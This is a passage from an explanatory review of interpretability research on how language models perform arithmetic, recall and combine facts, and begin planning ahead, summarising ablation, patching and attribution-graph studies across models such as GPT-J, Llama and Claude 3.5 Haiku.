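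Two ablation experiments give better evidence. In one, the researchers removed all the neurons that followed a given rule, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model still got most sums right, partly because several rules support each answer and partly because some neurons don't fire on prompts that fit their rule.

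For each prompt in the other experiment, the researchers used only the two numbers and the right answer to work out which rules applied, then removed the neurons that followed those rules most closely. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. So in all four models, the rules describe the neurons well enough to predict which ones matter for a particular calculation.

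### How rules combine to give 158

The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. One rule in this example comes from the Llama3-8B neuron for subtraction results between 150 and 180. The others only illustrate the kinds of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

226 and 68 are both even, so 226 − 68 is even. When divided by 5, 226 leaves a remainder of 1 and 68 leaves 3, so the result leaves 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to a remainder of 3. The only even numbers between 150 and 180 that leave a remainder of 3 are 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 is in a narrower range such as 150 to 160.

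The rules work by adding to logits, so the network has no need to strike out candidates one by one. If each of the four rules adds one point, the scores are:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 | 150 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
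| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the neuron for the narrow range doesn't fire, 158 ties with 168 and 178. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by different amounts, so losing one rarely changes the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more neurons whose rules matched the sum, on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the errors. But together those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less, either because they fired weakly or because the vectors they wrote did not favour it enough. The difference and the sample were both small, so this explanation is tentative.

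The bag of heuristics does not seem to replace an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia from step 23,000 of training, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each point, the neurons that would remain in the set at the end supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The study found no switch from one method to another like that in grokking, although one could have happened before step 23,000.

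### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents a number rather than from its neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With these smaller numbers and a short introduction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, far more than in the table above. Pythia got 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

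They gave GPT-J every number from 0 to 360 and looked at how the residual stream after the first layer changed as the number went up. Parts of it repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another part increased roughly in a straight line up to 99 and then jumped at 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase that climbs as it turns. The model's helix has several circles that share one line, so the vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix C multiplied by

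(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

These are nine quantities, while GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the number's approximate size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not prove that it does. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for its first number with that of a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new right answer rose. At the best layer, the actual vector raised it by 8.34, and a version rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21. Rebuilding the vector from nine directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted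 to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the vector also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

If a model has numbers on circles, it can add them as the Clock algorithm does, by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, after full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
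| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are near 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, does this in four stages:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
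3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

Good evidence supports most of this. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for over 80% of the heads' combined effect, and eleven of those twenty mainly moved the two original helices. At some layers, the nine quantities of the sum's helix described the last position better than 27 general-purpose directions did. GPT-J got 80% of the sums right using only about 1% of its neurons. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

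The evidence is weakest for stage 3, where the addition happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the middle MLPs take in the helices for the two numbers and output a helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas of the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation. A large set of narrow rules could in principle produce the same helix. The sum's helix also had less effect on the output in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which suggests that Llama uses other methods too.

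GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix well. When it answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were not more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which counts against a forgotten carry as the explanation. The model seems to go wrong when it reads the answer off the helix. If the four circles counted equally and scored candidates as the Clock does, 95 would score 4 for the sum 36 + 59, while 94 would score only 1.12. But 85 and 105 would each score 3.81, because they share the same points as 95 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The rules for remainders in the table for 226 − 68 also leave candidates that are ten apart.

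By the same calculation, 195 would score exactly 4, since all four periods divide 100. The model must rule it out some other way, perhaps with the straight-line part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons that write patterns of period 200, which could rule out 195 too.

The helix also contains a straight line along which a model could add, but this would be less precise than using the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7% of the variation along it, then added numbers by adding their positions. This gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error changes the answer, whereas on the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart.

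### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59. The graphs contain features rather than neurons and show several parallel paths.

One set of paths estimates the size of the answer to 36 + 59. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. A separate path finds the last digit by combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" in a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. This feature activates another for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

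This arrangement gets the tens digit right without carrying a 1, although Haiku describes carrying when asked how it added. The size estimate already roughly accounts for the last digits. It needs to be right to within about 5, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path stopped working but the size estimate remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size estimate without affecting the last-digit path. Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

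The table entries are there for a mathematical reason. A feature of this kind fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Suppose that one feature takes its input directly from the two numbers and fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If f is the weighted sum, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same contributions from 1, 2, 3 and 4. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which do not make 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to wait for an earlier step that recognises particular pairs.

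Haiku uses its table entries for more than sums written with a plus sign. The entry for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. A rule that covers only a few digits can therefore apply in many contexts.

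### A circuit for each digit

Haiku's circuit processes the last digit separately from the rest of the number. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models process every digit separately, even when they receive a three-digit number as a single token.

The researchers looked for neurons that distinguish the single-digit sums within a larger one. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both involve adding 7 and 1 in the units place. If a neuron fires similarly for all sums that share this step and differently for the others, it probably has something to do with the units digit. They scored every MLP neuron for each of the three digit positions and grouped those above a threshold into three circuits. At first, they used only sums with no carries.

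Then they swapped activations between sums. The answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the answer to 261 + 512 is 773. If the units circuit works independently, copying its activations from the second sum into the first should give 573, with only the last digit changed. These are the shares of additions in which such a swap produced exactly the intended answer:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
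| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps often failed to change the answer, but when probability shifted, it went mainly to the intended answer and only occasionally to one with other digits changed. This is good evidence for some separation between the digits, but weaker evidence for compact circuits. In Llama3-8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three digit circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%.

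The researchers also tried swaps that ought to cause a carry. The units digits of 347 + 415 add up to 12. If the units circuit handled carrying, copying its activations from that problem into 347 + 231 should give 582, with the 1 carried to the tens. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The neurons for the units digit therefore don't seem to pass a carry to the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles carrying, but they have not identified it. A size estimate like Haiku's could be that mechanism, since it makes an explicit carry unnecessary.

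### Do the accounts conflict?

The bag of heuristics and the helix look like rival theories. Nikankin and colleagues even put "without algorithms" in their title, while Kantamneni and Tegmark credit the models with one. But the same neuron can easily fit both descriptions. Suppose that a neuron's input follows the wave

cos(2π(s − 3)/5),

where s is the sum. The wave equals 1 when s leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5, about 0.31 when the remainder is 2 or 4, and about −0.81 when it is 0 or 1. If the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.5, it follows the rule "remainder 3 when divided by 5" exactly. Longer waves turn into ranges. A neuron that fires when cos(2π(s − 95)/100) is above 0.9 responds to sums from 88 to 102, and again from 188 to 202.

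Llama3.1-8B has neurons much like this. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which fall into separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period and writes to the circle with that period. So the neurons that look like remainder rules also produce the helix's circles.

The study was originally about months, weekdays and hours. When asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February, rather than moving round the circle of twelve on which it represents the months. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, it answered 14. They did the same with months questions that the model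 had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. The model gave the right sum for 63% of these questions, so the mistake often came in the conversion to a month.

Copying a sum of 14 also raised the probability of 114, which sometimes became the most likely answer. The two numbers have the same position on circles whose periods divide 100, and a question about months never requires the model to represent the hundreds.

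These results support a shared addition mechanism built on base-10 circles. They also show that a model can represent the months as a circle without using that circle to find the sum. The evidence from steering is a little weaker, because Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the answer by rotating them directly. Other signals probably carry part of the answer.

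Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be pieces of the digit circuits. In a small, informal check, they looked at the most digit-sensitive neurons in Llama3-8B and found heuristics of the familiar kinds, usually in the circuit where one would expect them. For example, a neuron that fires for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that fires for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. The arithmetic makes the suggestion plausible, because whether a number is even, or what remainder it leaves on division by 5, depends only on its last digit.

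Waves do not explain everything, however. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, and these do not repeat at regular intervals. Llama3-8B's neuron for results between 150 and 180 is also hard to explain with a single wave of period 100, which would peak again between 50 and 80. Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of a more varied set of rules that models use, and on the present evidence they are probably right.

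The disagreement is about how a model combines two numbers into their sum. If it multiplies cosines and sines, a single formula covers every pair, and that step counts as an algorithm. If it has learned a table entry for 6 and 9, another for 6 and 8, and so on, many separate rules produce the same circles. Either method could give right answers to two-digit sums, so right answers don't show which one a model uses. Haiku seems to have such a table for last digits. Nobody has isolated the combining step in GPT-J. Unlike GPT-J's, each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so Llama could compute the products in the formula more directly.

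On either view, nobody has shown that any of these models adds column by column. They compute partial results in parallel and combine them only at the end.

### The same neurons in words and code

People can add whether they see a sum, a story about apples or a line of code. Language models can too, but less evenly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as short word problems and as Python code. For multiplication, the share of right answers depended heavily on the format:

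| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The models might have a separate circuit for each format, or one circuit that works better in some formats than in others. To find out, the researchers ranked the important neurons for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank further down the rankings, which suggests that the models use a core set of neurons across formats, along with others that are more specialised.

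Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance in every format, while removing as many random ones had little effect. Keeping the shared neurons and replacing the activations of all other neurons in the later layers with their averages preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, once the lists included 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers untouched, so they concern the calculation itself and not how the model works out from a story which numbers to add.

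The shared neurons also tended to follow similar rules in each format. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The average over the four operations was 31%.

The researchers tested whether the shared neurons could correct a model's mistakes. They took problems that the model solved when written as code or as a word problem but failed when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

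Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures mostly come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from a different circuit. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the figures. In the successful repairs, both runs involved the same two numbers, so the copied activations probably already contained the right answer. Copying them might have corrected the output even if the failed run had used a different, faulty mechanism. The repair does show that the later layers can use the answer from these neurons, whichever format it came from. The removal tests and the overlap between the lists are better evidence that the formats share a circuit.

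### Longer numbers and other operations

All these accounts are strongest for short numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99, where the straight-line part of GPT-J's representation breaks, and Baeumel and colleagues stopped at 999. Above 999, Llama has to split a number into several tokens and produce the answer in several steps, carrying from one token to another. None of the experiments tests how it does this. Whether the rules found for short numbers predict errors on longer sums is a separate question.

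Models that read and write one digit at a time have a different task, even with short numbers, because they need only the next digit of the answer at each step. In Gemma 2 9B, one such model, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, which comes first. A circuit for the tens digit was present in a few layers and then shrank sharply, and there was none for the units digit. They suggest that the model uses the digits one place to the right to predict whether a carry will change the digit it is about to write. If they are right, this method would be closer to column addition than anything in the other models, although it would run from left to right.

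Subtraction seems to use the same representation of numbers as addition but largely different neurons. When GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, the helix worked almost as well as the actual vector. But in Llama3-8B, addition and subtraction shared only 9 to 20% of the 100 neurons in each layer that were most sensitive to a given digit.

Much less is known about multiplication and division. The helix did worse than general-purpose directions when GPT-J multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5, so the model must also use other information about the numbers. In Llama3-8B, the multiplication circuit needed more than three times as many attention heads and was the least faithful of the circuits for the four operations, at 0.90. The small networks that learned to multiply four-digit numbers stored and retrieved products of digits, but nobody has shown that pretrained language models do the same.

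## How do language models recall facts and combine them?

A model that has learned to add can work out a sum it never saw in training, but to recall which country the Colosseum is in, it must have stored the answer in some form, because nothing about the name implies Italy. For factual recall, the question of a general method is therefore whether the network retrieves stored facts in the same way for every subject, and whether it can combine any two of them.

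### Three steps to one fact

Researchers usually divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by Apple", the subject is Beats Music and the attribute is Apple. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-J and a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights complete such sentences. For each model, it used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

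In the first step, enrichment, early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, before the model has processed the relation. When the researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at this position were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention output cut it by less than 30%.

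In the second step, attention heads carry information about the relation to the last position. In the third, heads in later layers use that information to read the attribute from the subject's position. Geva and colleagues tested this by preventing the last position from attending to certain tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject did.

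The third step selects the answer from among many candidates. For 68% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the last position that favoured the final answer above all other tokens, even though that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. In about 30% of these cases, the weights of a single head already linked the subject's name to the attribute, so attention heads seem to store some facts too.

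How much attention and MLPs each contribute to recalling facts depends on the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that attention matters more than the MLPs in models based on Qwen, a family of open Chinese models.

### Adding up subject and relation

In this account, the relation picks out one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote its attributes, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the relation is. One such head still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, with almost the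 same preferences for every subject. The MLPs at the last position also promote countries in general. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation.

Only Italy gets support from both sides. The logits below are invented to show the effect:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (right) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 91% |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% |
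| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |
| basketball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

With the subject's contribution alone, Italy and Rome would each have a probability of 48%. Adding the contributions together separates them so clearly because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why networks can use parts that also raise the logits of wrong answers. Several simple parts may also be easier to learn than one longer procedure.

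This is a bag of heuristics like the one that language models use for arithmetic. Adding heuristics together can give exactly the right answer. For instance, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a network could add 1 point if the number is even and 1 if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, however large the number.

Facts are harder to recall when a subject has two attributes of the same kind. Albert Einstein, for example, was born in Germany and died in the United States. Heads that promote Einstein's attributes and heads that promote countries would support both answers, so their sum can't determine where he died. The model also has to connect the relation to the subject. The mixed heads might do this, since the relation's tokens already carry some information about the subject by the time these heads read them, but Chughtai and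 colleagues did not study that transfer closely. Their dataset was also small, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so recall in those models may be less purely additive.

### Relations as linear maps

For some relations, there is a simpler description of how the model gets from subject to attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the enriched vector s at the subject's last token and the final vector o from which the model reads its answer. They then tested whether

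o ≈ βWs + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b depend only on the relation, and β is a scaling factor fixed for each model. They estimated W and b from the model's response to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples, and applied the result to other subjects. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar.

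The team tried 47 relations in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They also ran the map backwards to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". For relations that the map fitted well, these edits worked about as well as inserting the other subject's whole vector, which is good evidence that the map describes a calculation the model uses.

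Other relations did not fit a linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map matched more than 6% of its answers. Linear maps did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because a single layer cannot encode so many possible answers this way. Research into predicting which relations are linear continued in October 2026 with *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

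A linear relation is a general method of retrieval in that one rule covers all subjects, but it only reads out facts that earlier layers have already added to s. The same map did much worse on the subject's vector before those layers added the facts.

The linear and additive accounts are partly compatible. The term b is the same for every subject, so it can only favour a set of answers, as the relation heads do. But W differs between relations, so Ws could favour the United States for Einstein's place of death and Germany for his place of birth, whereas a head that promotes the same attributes for every relation can't switch between the two countries.

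The maps also show that a model can retrieve a fact and still give the wrong answer. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the statement a third time, GPT-J completed it correctly only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the subject's vector gave the right answer for 54% of the same prompts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first find Texas and then its capital, Austin. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result, here Texas, the bridge entity. Alternatively, the model could associate Dallas directly with Austin.

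In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both a two-step path and a shortcut to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The shortcut runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

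Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the second hop must use the bridge entity, and it works for more than one state. Replacing Texas with places other than US states sometimes required stronger activations. This is a detailed result about one prompt, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

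*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used many prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It tested whether the indirect description made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally (the first hop), and whether strengthening this recall made the model use more of what it had stored about him (the second hop). The evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Results varied widely, and for some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed the full two-hop path.

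Right answers are weak evidence that a model combines facts, because the subject and the answer may have appeared together in its training text. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" simply because her name often appears near that country's. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions where the subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

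### Hopping too late

One explanation for failures on the second hop is that the model finishes the first hop too late. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late*, using six open models and prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped any prompt that a model could still answer after "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed.

To find out when each hop happens, researchers copied an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) first appeared at the end of the subject around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it did not. In the correct cases, the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 14. A model that completes the first hop late has to find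 the second fact in its remaining layers, which may not contain it.

The team then took an activation from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected 32 to 66% of failures on questions where the model could recall both facts separately. These figures are generous, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The results still suggest that many models have the necessary facts but reach the second lookup too late to use them.

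*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve hops in order from lower to higher layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) points to evidence that higher layers often fail to use the bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

### Composition and comparison

The clearest account of why the second hop fails comes from a small transformer trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 facts and on many two-hop combinations of them, but left 5% of the facts out of all the combinations. They could then test the model both on new combinations of facts it had seen combined in other ways and on combinations of facts it had seen only individually.

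After about 14,000 training steps, the model got nearly all its training examples right, but at most 9% of new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations. With about fifty times as much training, it grokked and got almost all of these new combinations right. But it never combined facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues patched activations and found that the lower layers look up the bridge entity and the upper layers look up the answer. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact. Training pushes them to store a fact only if it appears as the second hop of some combination, which the withheld facts never did. When the model had to combine those facts, the first hop still worked, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact to retrieve.

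Storing facts twice still takes less storage than memorising every combination. A lookup table needs 40,000 entries for the single facts plus 342,000 for the combinations, because each of the 38,000 facts used in combinations has nine trained combinations. Two copies of the facts need at most 80,000 entries. This helps explain why the model eventually switched to the two-hop circuit. The speed of grokking depended on the number of combinations per fact, not on the total amount of data, which suggests that the critical training set size in Varma and colleagues' theory partly reflects what the data contain.

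Comparison worked much better. The researchers trained another model to decide, for example, which of two entities was younger. It again had to grok, but afterward it could correctly compare entities even when it had seen the relevant facts only on their own. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the model can do both at once in the lower layers, with only one stored copy of each fact, and compare the values in the upper layers.

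In both tasks, the network learned a procedure that generalises to new combinations, but for composition the procedure depends on a second, incomplete store of facts. A variant of the model that shared weights between layers did better on the withheld facts, as we would expect if this explanation is correct.

Experiments on larger models also fit the explanation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts, could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Natural facts appear in many contexts in ordinary training text, so the later layers probably store their own copies.

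*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calculates the size of transformers constructed to answer multi-hop questions. With N entities and R relations, those that answer a k-hop question in one pass need either vectors whose length grows like Rᵏ log N or an MLP whose width grows like N × R. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, one layer with vectors of length about R log N + k is enough. For 10 relations and three hops, Rᵏ is 1,000, while R is 10. Tests on small trained transformers showed the same trade-off.

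### Unwritten hops in newer models

Newer models can do more than the experiments from 2023 and 2024 showed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. He designed the questions so that models were unlikely to have memorised the combinations of facts and would score below 5% by always giving the most common answer.

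| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini got 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right. Filler tokens give the model more positions to work in, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. A shortage of layers therefore can't be the only reason for the failures. Gemini's scores may be somewhat too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround to detect it.

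*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do at most roughly four to five hops without writing them out, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping (running the same layers more than once) is particularly useful for such questions because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. That would address the problem that Biran and Wang each identified. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies looped models on chains of up to 25 facts, in which the result of each lookup becomes part of the key for the next.

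Open models still have trouble combining facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, although they could recall every fact separately. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving facts from the weights at the right moment.

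Having the facts in the prompt does not always help, though. The same models could find a point two steps away in a network described in the prompt only 9 to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested research models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth years and matched each of them with another person born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

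### The reversal curse

Suppose a model learns that Mira Voss wrote *The Salt Orchard* from text that always puts the author's name before the title. It may complete "Mira Voss wrote" correctly but fail to name the author when given the title. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. A general algorithm for addition, such as the Clock, doesn't have this problem because its formula treats both numbers alike, so a network that can use it to add 55 and 71 can also add 71 and 55.

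The recall circuit offers an explanation. Early layers enrich the vector for Mira Voss, and later heads read the book's title from it. As Chughtai and colleagues point out, training on the forward sentence strengthens only these parts, and nothing in them leads from the book back to the author. Most current models also use separate weights for reading a word and for producing it, so they represent the author's name differently as input and as output. The circuit provided only indirect evidence for this explanation, but later theory supports it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only on forward facts, the weights for the reverse direction stay at zero, so the right author scores no higher than any wrong one.

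A standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with the author never trains it to predict the author from the title, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. Other training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in, which can greatly reduce the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on four sets of reversal tests. Both worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that comes first in the forward sentence. The paper found little sign of a single representation of the fact that the model could use in both directions, and its probes suggested that the model had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries.

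## Do language models plan ahead as they write?

A language model could finish a rhyming couplet by writing whatever makes sense and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so we can't tell from the text alone which one a model used. Some models also write out a plan before they answer, but this section is about plans that exist only in the network's activations.

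### Two conditions for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in April 2026, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen say a model engages in latent planning when it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model both to produce that word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write text that prepares for it (backward planning).

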